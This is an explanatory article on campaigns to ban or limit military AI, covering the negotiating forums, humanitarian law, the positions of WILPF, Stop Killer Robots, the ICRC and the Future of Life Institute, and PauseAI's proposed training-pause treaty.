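# Campaigns against military AI and their part in intergovernmental AI governance

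## Military AI and the bodies that negotiate over it

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. It includes weapons that find their own targets, software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, and routine work such as sorting intelligence or routing spare parts. Since 2013, peace organisations, human rights lawyers and AI researchers have campaigned to prohibit some or all of it.

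Governments discuss military AI in several forums. In Geneva they discuss autonomous weapons under a treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In New York they pass resolutions by majority vote. Some also endorse voluntary declarations at summits. The UN's newest AI bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue that the General Assembly set up in 2025, deal only with civilian AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

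### Weapons, targeting software and general-purpose models

An autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a killer robot, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention once it is activated. A small drone can do this with a camera, an onboard computer and a program trained to recognise certain kinds of object in the camera's images. When the program recognises one, the drone steers towards it.

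On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian military investigators examined that wreck and several others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI pick the final target, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI on board a machine, and unencrypted object-recognition code in the wreckage. The investigators work for one side in the war, and code in a wreck is better evidence of what a drone could do than of what it did on a given flight.

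Other drones fall just short of the definition. A person selects the target for the Bumblebee, which also flies in Ukraine, and the drone then carries out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The US military's policy, Directive 3000.09, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and prohibits neither. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

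States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and the definition would determine how much a treaty regulates. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, because a looser definition might include guided missiles. Most other states answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would exclude too many weapons.

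Decision-support systems propose or rank targets or actions, and a human then approves or rejects them. The best-known current case is the Maven Smart System, a US command and intelligence platform that runs on software from the company Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate was roughly one target every ninety seconds. Many people worked in parallel, so we can't infer from this how long anyone spent on a single decision, but former officials told O'Connor that the humans behind such systems may be unable to keep up. A rule against autonomous weapons would not cover Maven, because a person formally makes the decision.

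General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind Claude and ChatGPT, are AI systems that can do many kinds of task. Nobody built them for war, but anyone with an account can try to use them for it. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) covers a report in which Anthropic, Claude's maker, says an Iran-linked adversary used Claude to try to target US naval forces. The термin "Iran-linked" does not specify whether the user belonged to Iran's armed forces. The US military gets such models through contracts, such as OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, the current name of the Defense Department.

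One operation can involve all of this technology. According to Transformer, drones in Ukraine often run a lightweight vision model on board for split-second recognition, while a distant data centre does the rest of the computation. A large language model can therefore contribute to a strike without running on the weapon itself.

### What the laws of war already require

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to these systems whether or not states write a treaty on them. Three of its duties come up constantly in the debate, and they are set out most fully in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States has not joined that protocol, but governments widely accept the core duties as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

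**Distinction** requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Uniforms and tanks are easier to recognise than changes in a person's protection. A soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is protected, and a civilian who takes up arms loses protection while fighting. Recognising these cases requires judging behaviour and intent, which a program trained on the shapes of objects may get badly wrong.

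**Proportionality** prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no ratio between the two. Software may be able to estimate how many people are in a building, but the military value of destroying it depends on the commander's plan and can change within the hour.

**Precaution** is a duty of care before and during an attack. Those who plan the attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the weapon and timing that will harm civilians least, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. A commander who has launched a drone with no radio link cannot call it off. With decision-support systems, the question is whether an officer who approves a long list of proposed targets has verified any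 of them.

The expert group in Geneva has accepted by consensus that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. States disagree about whether existing law is enough. Russia contends that it already governs these technologies, while most participating governments hold that its drafters never had automated targeting in mind, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). On a narrower question, Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argue that the law already implies a requirement of human control and judgement, while the United States regards control and judgement as useful guidance for complying with the law, not as legal requirements in themselves.

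### How each forum decides

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) exists to ban or restrict particular weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. It is a framework treaty, with a short main text of general provisions and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties can add protocols for new weapons, which is why states took up autonomous weapons under the CCW. The 128 parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. Between those meetings, the Group of Governmental Experts drafts texts for the parties to consider. Despite its name, the group is open to all of them.

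The CCW makes all its decisions by consensus. The chair asks whether the meeting agrees and, if no government objects, declares the matter decided. One government can therefore block a treaty, a single word, or the agenda. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that two annual CCW meetings in November 2026 ended without adopting their agendas after Russia attached conditions to its consent.

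Decision-making by consensus has little written basis. The rule on decisions in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refers back to an article of the convention. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) of the previous review conference is firmer. It records that the president affirmed that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and had never taken a vote. Consensus is therefore largely a habit, but the states it protects have good reason to defend it. They can also argue that rules on weapons do little good if the countries with the most weapons stay outside them. Russia has said that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, within the consensus framework.

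The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and each of the 193 member states has a vote. Drafts on disarmament go to its First Committee before the full Assembly. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted its third resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia, the United States and Israel voted against it but could not block it. The resolution does not bind them, however, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind any state, including those that vote for them. The Assembly can still convene talks and assign work to the secretary-general. Through a 2024 resolution it convened two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, and through another it had the secretary-general collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons.

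At the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, the organisers prepare a text and each government decides whether to endorse it. China, for example, declined to endorse the 2024 text. No state can veto the text, and endorsing it creates no legal duty. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from 2023, works the same way. Bruun and colleagues note that when the UN secretary-general asked for views, some contributors called such initiatives useful but warned that they could fragment efforts and weaken the UN's more inclusive one.

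### Who campaigns, and what they may do in the room

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch helped to found the coalition and supplies much of its legal argument. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a peace organisation founded in 1915, publishes detailed reports on meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) through its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit with close ties to AI researchers, organised a 2015 open letter in which more than 1,000 of them urged the UN to ban autonomous weapons. PauseAI, which began in 2023, wants a halt to the training of more powerful general AI, whether for military or civilian customers.

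None of them can vote or block anything in any of these forums. What they can do varies.

The campaigns are observers in the CCW. Under the 2006 draft rules, NGOs may attend public meetings, submit papers on matters in which they have special competence, and receive the conference documents, all at their own expense. To speak in a plenary meeting, they need an invitation from the presiding officer and the approval of the meeting. By custom they get both, as when three NGOs joined the general exchange of views in 2001.

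Russia has challenged that custom for years. In 2023 it argued that observers should speak only in informal mode (Varella and Acheson, 2023, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*), and in November 2024 the parties held their entire annual meeting informally because of the same dispute. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate argued that the rules give NGOs no automatic right to speak (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, machine transcript). That is hard to dispute given the 2006 wording. The delegate added that Russia did not oppose NGO participation as such, only "politicized" accusations against states. Russia's main target seems to be the European Union, also an observer, which has regularly used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. But the restrictions Russia wants would apply to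 every observer, and because the parties confirm their rules by consensus, a single state could block campaigners from speaking, just as it could block the treaty they want.

The conference's plenary meetings are normally public, but the 2006 draft rules let states negotiate proposals in private, and working groups generally meet in private. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the decisive wording changed repeatedly in November 2026 during a closed meeting that ran through the last night. Campaigners therefore do much of their work beforehand, in corridors and at side events, which are briefings held around the official sessions. The expert group's March 2026 session had two side events on a single day. Governments may also choose their own advisers, and the 2006 draft rules do not stop them from appointing someone from an NGO.

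At the First Committee, NGOs may follow open meetings, speak in a session the committee reserves for them, give papers to delegates and hold side events, but they cannot submit a draft resolution. The Assembly's informal consultations have been more open, and civil society groups took part in the May 2025 meeting alongside states. The host of each REAIM summit decides whom to invite. NGOs share panels there with companies, academics and military officers, and may lobby over the text, but only governments endorse it.

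The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a different standing from all of these, although it too wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. States gave it a role in the Geneva Conventions, which nearly every country has joined. It visits prisoners of war, for instance, and offers its services to both sides of a conflict. Governments also look to it as an authority on what humanitarian law means. The 2006 draft rules reflect this standing. They allow ICRC representatives to take part as observers in the deliberations of a review conference and its subsidiary bodies, so that states can draw on their expertise, whereas NGOs have a right only to attend the public meetings.

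The ICRC has no vote either, but delegations that would ignore a campaigner will listen to it. In 2025 the expert group could not agree on whether its work should cover only "lethal" weapons. The ICRC suggested clarifying that a system does not stop being "lethal" just because a particular use of it kills nobody. The resulting proposal won initial support even from Israel and the United States.

### Timeline

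| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | NGOs launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. |
| May 2014 | CCW parties hold their first informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. |
| 2017 | The Group of Governmental Experts takes over the work. |
| 2019 | The expert group agrees on guiding principles, among them that humans stay responsible for the use of weapons. |
| February 2023 | The Netherlands hosts the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. |
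| December 2023 | The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on autonomous weapons. |
| May 2025 | States hold the first UN-mandated consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. |
| November 2026 | The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ends without a mandate to negotiate a treaty; the expert group is to draft an instrument in 2027–28, with its legal status still open. |

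## Choosing what to oppose

A campaign against military AI has to decide how much of it to oppose. WILPF wants armed forces to give up AI altogether. Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC and the Future of Life Institute want a treaty only on autonomous weapons, and they disagree about which ones it should ban. PauseAI bases its demand on how powerful a model is, regardless of who uses it, so it can't be ranked with the others by how much military AI it opposes.

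### Four demands

Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, urges states to stop using AI in the military domain, to pass national laws to that effect and to pursue a global prohibition. This would cover every military use, including software that schedules supply convoys as well as software that guides drones. Acheson separately urges states not to develop autonomous or AI-enabled weapons, asks engineers never to work on military AI, and asks banks and pension funds not to finance it.

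Acheson makes no exception for defence and does not define AI. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem for a total prohibition than for a partial one, because every modern army runs software that somebody could call AI, even spam filters. Acheson rejects regulation as an alternative, arguing that it cannot hold back the companies that seek profit and power from the technology. WILPF also opposes all war, so it does not count a lost military advantage as a drawback.

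Stop Killer Robots, whose more than 270 member organisations include WILPF, asks for less. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* describes a treaty on all weapons that detect a target and apply force to it on the basis of sensor inputs, without an immediate human command. Within that group, the coalition would prohibit two kinds:

- weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, such as those whose user cannot limit where or how long they operate, or whose mission can change without human approval;
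- weapons that target people, even when a human has control.

The treaty would allow the rest under rules on design and use. Stop Killer Robots' *FAQ Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* explains that the treaty's scope is broad so that problematic technology does not escape regulation, while its restrictions are narrower. The group's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) says that meaningful human control requires a user who understands how the weapon works and the setting in which it will operate, a weapon that is predictable and reliable, and the ability for the user to limit the weapon in time and space. The submission leaves decision-support systems outside the treaty because they are not autonomous weapons.

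The ICRC has also proposed two bans, and has asked for binding rules since 2021. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026), the fullest account of its demand, states explicitly that the ICRC does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. The bans would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to target people directly.

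The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains draft treaty language for the second ban. It would outlaw weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with weapons whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the general description, such as a shape or a heat signature, that the weapon compares with its sensor data. The wording follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and the ICRC regards mines as crude autonomous weapons.

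All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. A hotel where troops are staying is also a lawful target, but only while they are there, and a weapon launched in the morning may not detect that they left at noon. The ICRC also wants limits on how long and how widely a weapon operates and how many attacks it can make, and would allow its use only where there are no civilians. Where feasible, a person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. If that is not feasible, the weapon must destroy or disable itself.

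The ICRC is stricter on attacks against objects than Stop Killer Robots, whose policy does not require targets to be military by nature. The scope of the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is less clear. In one passage the ICRC gives the example of weapons whose functioning changes through machine learning after activation. In another it says that any weapon that uses machine learning is likely to be unpredictable, which might rule out most drones that recognise tanks with a trained vision model. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One (2021) to expect this kind of argument over terms if states took up the ICRC's proposals.

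The Future of Life Institute calls for a legally binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons outright, which sounds broader than the ICRC's demand. However, *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) counts as autonomous only those weapons that identify, select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It describes missile defence, support for human decisions and more accurate recognition of lawful targets as acceptable, even beneficial, uses of AI. The institute does not propose a second tier of rules for permitted weapons, and it would accept national rules or political declarations as steps towards a ban if states will not agree to one.

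### Four systems under each demand

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. The one in the table searches for the heat and outline of a human body. The ship's gun is a close-in weapon, used as a last defence against missiles that arrive too fast for a sailor to aim at.

| System | WILPF | Stop Killer Robots | ICRC | Future of Life Institute |
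|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that picks out people by sensor profile | Prohibit | Prohibit, even under human control | Prohibit | Prohibit unless a person keeps meaningful control |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles | Prohibit | Allow under meaningful human control | Allow, with limits on use and supervision | Allow |
| Software that ranks human targets for approval | Prohibit | Outside the weapons treaty; wants further rules | Outside the weapons treaty; allow if a person judges the attack | Allow if a person keeps control |
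| Language model that summarises intelligence | Prohibit | Outside the weapons treaty | Outside the weapons treaty; allow as an aid to judgement | Allow |

All four groups would prohibit the munition if nobody supervises it. If an operator watches its video feed and can call off the attack, the Future of Life Institute's definition may no longer cover it. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would still prohibit it because it targets people.

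States have so far declined to adopt the ban the campaigns want on weapons that target people. In August 2026 the ICRC complained that the expert group's draft did not prohibit these weapons and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, as earlier versions had. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also criticised the draft for not prohibiting the targeting of people, but urged governments to open negotiations on it and add the prohibition there. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December, after the review conference had ended, still called for the prohibition.

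WILPF differs from everyone else on the naval gun. The ICRC classes the gun as an autonomous weapon but has little objection to how navies use it, because it fires at objects that are military by nature, usually where there are no civilians, and an operator supervises it and can stop it. A navy that followed WILPF's text would give up the gun, or at least develop no more of them. Acheson's recommendation covers autonomous weapons as well as AI-enabled ones, so it would apply even if the gun runs on fixed rules and contains no AI.

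Opinion on the ranking software is harder to put in a table. None of the three narrower demands would ban it. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial intelligence* nevertheless warns that a weapons treaty alone "may not be enough" and asks for other legal instruments on AI in the use of force. The coalition also points out that an army could connect a ranking program to a drone that strikes whatever is on the list. The combination would be an autonomous weapon, even if the ranking program were unchanged.

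How these positions apply to the language model depends on where its summary goes. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* defines decision support broadly enough to include tools that only compile data and present an analysis. An officer who reads a summary of radio intercepts and then orders an attack would still have to judge whether the attack is lawful, using whatever other information is reasonably available. Only WILPF would bar the officer from using the summary.

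### The case against the weapons

**Dignity.** Stop Killer Robots would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, even if the weapons never made a mistake. Their sensors reduce a person to a pattern, and the coalition regards killing on that basis as an affront to human dignity, whether the person is a soldier or a civilian. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that an ICRC expert said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Human Rights Watch, in a report quoted by Common Dreams, likewise says its concern would remain if the weapons made no errors, which it considers extremely unlikely. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had already argued to the Human Rights Council that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings,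 and had asked states for moratoria on the weapons.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), doubts that victims of these weapons suffer any special indignity. War already kills people in degrading ways, and nobody looks at a soldier before a shell fired from twenty kilometres away hits him. Campaigners can answer that a gunner chose to fire at that place at that moment, and that someone can ask the gunner why. That difference is real, but it concerns the gunner more than the victim.

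The dignity argument holds that it is wrong to turn people into data and kill them on that basis. Better sensors will not make this argument obsolete, but a government that does not share the intuition has little reason to accept it. The argument also covers more than the treaty Stop Killer Robots wants. If it is right, an army does the same wrong when it uses software to rank people as targets, at least when the officer who approves the strike adds no judgment of their own.

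**Accountability.** In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He thought nobody could be responsible for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous machine, because the programmer cannot foresee what it will do, the commander does not control it, and punishing it is meaningless. He concluded that using such a machine would be unethical. Acheson asks who would be responsible for civilians killed with the help of any military AI. In *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (2021), Jones adds that it might be unfair to convict an operator for what nobody could have foreseen.

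The military lawyer Michael Schmitt disagrees, arguing in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that a human always decides to field the weapon and is accountable for that decision. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman add in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that criminal trials are only one of the ways states enforce the laws of war.

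On this point the ICRC agrees with Schmitt that a human always makes the decision to attack. In its view the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, so that person must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. In theory this closes much of the accountability gap, but nobody could fulfil that duty for an unpredictable weapon. The accountability argument is therefore a fairly strong reason to ban unpredictable weapons, but a much weaker reason to ban a ship's gun that fires only at fast objects on a collision course with the ship.

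**Distinguishing civilians and protected soldiers.** The ICRC's examples show how hard it is to tell who is protected. A sensor may register much the same movement when a soldier lays down a rifle to surrender as when a soldier lifts one to shoot. Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base for personal gain keeps legal protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it during the theft. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Sparrow had already singled out surrender as a difficulty for machines.

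Schmitt replies that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could use it lawfully anywhere. Even if a weapon cannot recognise civilians, a commander could release it against tanks in a remote desert, or at sea far from shipping lanes, without harming any civilians. That seems right about civilians and tanks, but it works less well for infantry, since soldiers surrender and fall wounded in deserts too. The ICRC warns that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could amount to a denial of quarter, the long-established war crime of conducting an attack so as to leave no survivors.

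Part of the ICRC's case is that only humans can reliably interpret gestures in context, which better models could disprove. Another part does not depend on technology: whoever activates the weapon cannot know who will trigger it, and a person's legal status can change within seconds. A better model would help at the moment of the strike, but the law requires the judgement to be the human's, and the human made it earlier. Those who trust the machine would have to argue that a commander may rely on its skill as on that of a well-trained soldier. The ICRC rejects that argument because a soldier has legal duties and a machine cannot.

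**Bias.** Stop Killer Robots argues that AI systems inevitably reproduce society's prejudices, so weapons that target people would put racialised and marginalised groups at greater risk. Acheson cites *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The programs were not weapons, and they are now old. Defenders of such weapons can reply that a program's errors are easier to measure and correct than those of a frightened young soldier.

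Acheson's better point is that an army can build the bias in on purpose. Israeli forces used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Acheson cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call that the human check consisted of confirming that the target was male, which one source said took about twenty seconds. Correcting the training data would not help, because the officers were treating being male as a sign of guilt. Lavender is also a decision-support system, so a weapons treaty would not cover it.

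**Proliferation and escalation.** The Future of Life Institute worries most about small, cheap drones that need no rare materials. An army that buys twice as many rifles needs twice as many soldiers to fire them, but one person could in theory release thousands of drones. Jones therefore calls such drones potential weapons of mass destruction, and expects them to reach terrorists and warlords once major powers mass-produce them. The ICRC fears that they would also be used by police, who may use lethal force only as a last resort under human rights law.

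A treaty binds states, however, and terrorists would ignore it. It also could not remove the parts from the market, as the commercial Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia wreck suggests. The best answer is that a ban would keep factories from producing finished weapons by the hundred thousand, leaving fewer to steal or resell. The ICRC notes that the mine treaty greatly reduced the number of victims without eliminating mines. That precedent is encouraging, but drones are much easier than mines to improvise from hobby shop parts.

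Jones cites a war game by the research organisation RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. War games can reveal how something might go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often it would. The worry is plausible, since two automated forces could exchange fire before either government knew. But a faster decision-support system would raise much of the same risk, and so might a ship's gun that fired at the wrong aircraft.

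### The case for the weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they do not act out of fear or revenge. A robot also need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. Heyns, despite asking for a moratorium, granted that robots would not act out of panic or spite, and would not rape. The US government argued in a 2018 paper for the expert group, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

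Acheson replies that a machine without anger also has no mercy, and would never hesitate to carry out a cruel order. Acheson also recalls that governments promised that armed drones would be precise. In the "signature strikes" that followed, the United States attacked people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, often without knowing who they were, and Acheson attributes thousands of civilian casualties to the practice. The missiles were accurate, but the choice of targets was the problem, and an autonomous weapon would take over that choice.

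Arkin was describing a research goal, not a measured result, and supported a moratorium until the technology could meet the standard. If it does, most of the gain in accuracy seems possible without full autonomy, because the same software could advise a person who then decides. The Future of Life Institute takes this view, welcoming AI that, under human control, helps forces tell combatants from civilians. A person can't make the decision when there is no time or no radio link, but in those situations the argument for full autonomy rests on military need rather than precision.

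Governments have a duty to protect the soldiers they send to fight, and autonomous weapons can take on some of the danger, such as entering a building in a soldier's place. The US paper adds that this could also benefit civilians, since troops who are not in danger have less need to shoot immediately in self-defence. Acheson and Jones accept that the weapons would reduce losses for the side that has them, but they see this as the danger. Governments that lose fewer soldiers may go to war more readily, and the people who live where the war is fought would suffer for it.

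Both claims may well be true. Which matters more depends largely on who is fighting and why. For a country under invasion, saving soldiers is almost entirely a gain, because it did not choose the war. A campaigner in a country that others have repeatedly bombed with drones has good reason to worry more about the lower threshold for war. Neither argument is a reason to oppose the ship's gun, which protects sailors without making it much easier to start a war.

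Schmitt, and Anderson and Waxman, argue that existing law is enough because its rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution already forbid the worst uses. Anderson and Waxman add that autonomy develops gradually, so a ban would have no obvious starting point, and that a ban might deprive civilians of protection if the technology turned out well.

The ICRC agrees with more of this than its call for a treaty suggests. It derives its proposals from existing law, and says that a rigorous national review of each new weapon should already lead to many of the same limits. It argues for a treaty because states disagree about what the law requires, so a reviewer in one country may approve a weapon that a reviewer in another would reject. It also argues that states have often banned weapons that the general rules did not clearly forbid, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. The expert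 group's debates on human control have shown that states do disagree about the law. But a treaty settles the disagreement only among the states that join, and a state that now rejects the stricter reading has an obvious motive to stay out.

A state under attack may need autonomous weapons. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, but an autonomous weapon doesn't need one. Missiles may also arrive faster than a crew can respond. A state that gives up such weapons while its enemy keeps them takes a risk that a campaign group does not share. The ICRC concedes that military powers have been reluctant to disarm under the mine ban before their rivals do. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

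The narrower demands meet part of this objection. They allow the ship's gun, and the ICRC's definition also leaves out drones that lock on to a target a person has already chosen, as Ukraine's Bumblebee does, so a defender's drones could still fly through jamming in the last part of an attack. A defender would lose drones that set out with no link to an operator and find soldiers by themselves, which an army short of troops might badly want. WILPF's demand makes no such exceptions, because WILPF opposes war itself, a position that will persuade few governments already under attack.

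One of the ICRC's arguments for banning autonomous weapons that target people has weakened over time. The ICRC says that such a ban would fit present practice, because armies use autonomous weapons against objects, and that bans work best before a weapon reaches the battlefield. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots was saying that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons in places such as Ukraine. If armies have started to use them against people, the comparison with blinding lasers, which states banned before anyone fielded them, no longer holds, and landmines are the closer precedent.

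### What a weapons treaty leaves out

A narrow demand suits a campaign because diplomats can draft it and governments can accept it without giving up their logistics software or missile defences. The ICRC has drafted one in a couple of sentences, and in August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Governments are much further from WILPF's position. In 2024 the General Assembly asked for views on the "opportunities" as well as the challenges of other military AI, presuming that armies would keep using it.

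However, much of the AI that armies now use to choose targets is decision support like Maven, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover as long as a person approves the strikes. Legal scholars made this point in a 2025 submission published by the Asser Institute, a Dutch research centre for international law. They observe that the debate had focused on autonomous weapons for a decade while armies brought AI into targeting.

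That approval may mean little, because people tend to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. The ICRC describes this tendency, called automation bias, as stronger under pressure, and it calls an officer who attacks solely because of the software's output a "human rubber stamp". UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reported on a panel whose speakers agreed that a few seconds to approve a target is not meaningful control. Stop Killer Robots says that strikes with only nominal human approval "do not sit far from" strikes by autonomous weapons. A treaty could make matters slightly worse, since an army could comply by adding a button for someone to press.

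But decision support is much harder to prohibit. The ICRC says that some armies already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack will kill, and that AI could also warn troops of civilians nearby or recognise the emblem on a hospital. A ban on all such software would take these tools away. A ban on bad use would have to specify how long an officer must spend on a target, or what evidence the officer must see, and an inspector could not tell from the program whether officers had complied. Verification is a problem for autonomous weapons too, because, as the ICRC notes, a software update can turn an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one. With decision support there may be no update to find, because the program is the same however long the officer spends on the file.

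Campaigners have begun to widen their demands. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace institute, lists decision support among the three matters it considers most pressing in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Stop Killer Robots wants states to adapt the rules they develop for autonomous weapons to other tools, in separate instruments whose content it has not yet specified. Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand, in their *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* (2025), instead propose one new agreement covering both military AI and autonomous weapons. The same agreement would then apply whether or not a person has to approve an attack. But it would also give reluctant governments more to object to and reopen a text on which diplomats have spent years, so campaigners would probably have to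 wait longer for any treaty.

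## PauseAI's position and what a pause would mean for armed forces

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023 because he feared that AI could soon cause human extinction. The group wants to halt the training of more powerful general AI until somebody knows how to make such systems safe. The 2024 and 2025 versions of its proposal do not mention armies or weapons. A pause would still affect armed forces, because they now buy the same general-purpose models as everyone else.

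### The treaty PauseAI wants

PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty that every UN member state would sign. The treaty would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to bombs. Developers would need the AI agency's approval to release new models or to carry out any training run above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. This threshold is low, since a model of that size can run on a phone.

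A stricter rule would apply to the most powerful general systems. Nobody could train one unless its safety was guaranteed, and a model would fall under this rule if it met any of three conditions:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters, or a trillion;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations;
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023.

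The proposal exempts narrow AI, and gives the example of image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

PauseAI (2025) kept the two numerical limits, but instead of a comparison with GPT-4 it used a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, so the threshold barely changed. The leading models passed it long ago. Their makers seldom publish parameter counts or training computation, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's xAI in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the limit on training computation.

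A model can also be under PauseAI's limits on computation and parameters and still be too capable. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That is less than a third of PauseAI's computation limit, and the model's 671 billion parameters are also under the limit, but its makers reported a score of 88.5% on MMLU. The MIRI draft would have prohibited the model because it bans training above 10²⁴ operations.

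The April 2026 version gives other countries more say over what happens after a pause. PauseAI (2026) would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even a safe one, and object to the instructions or values its owners give it. If enough countries refused, the country that built the system could not use it as a weapon. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the group's British chapter, adds that the international agency would control any superhuman AI before its deployment and could use it to enforce the agreement. The agency might then control a system more powerful than any army.

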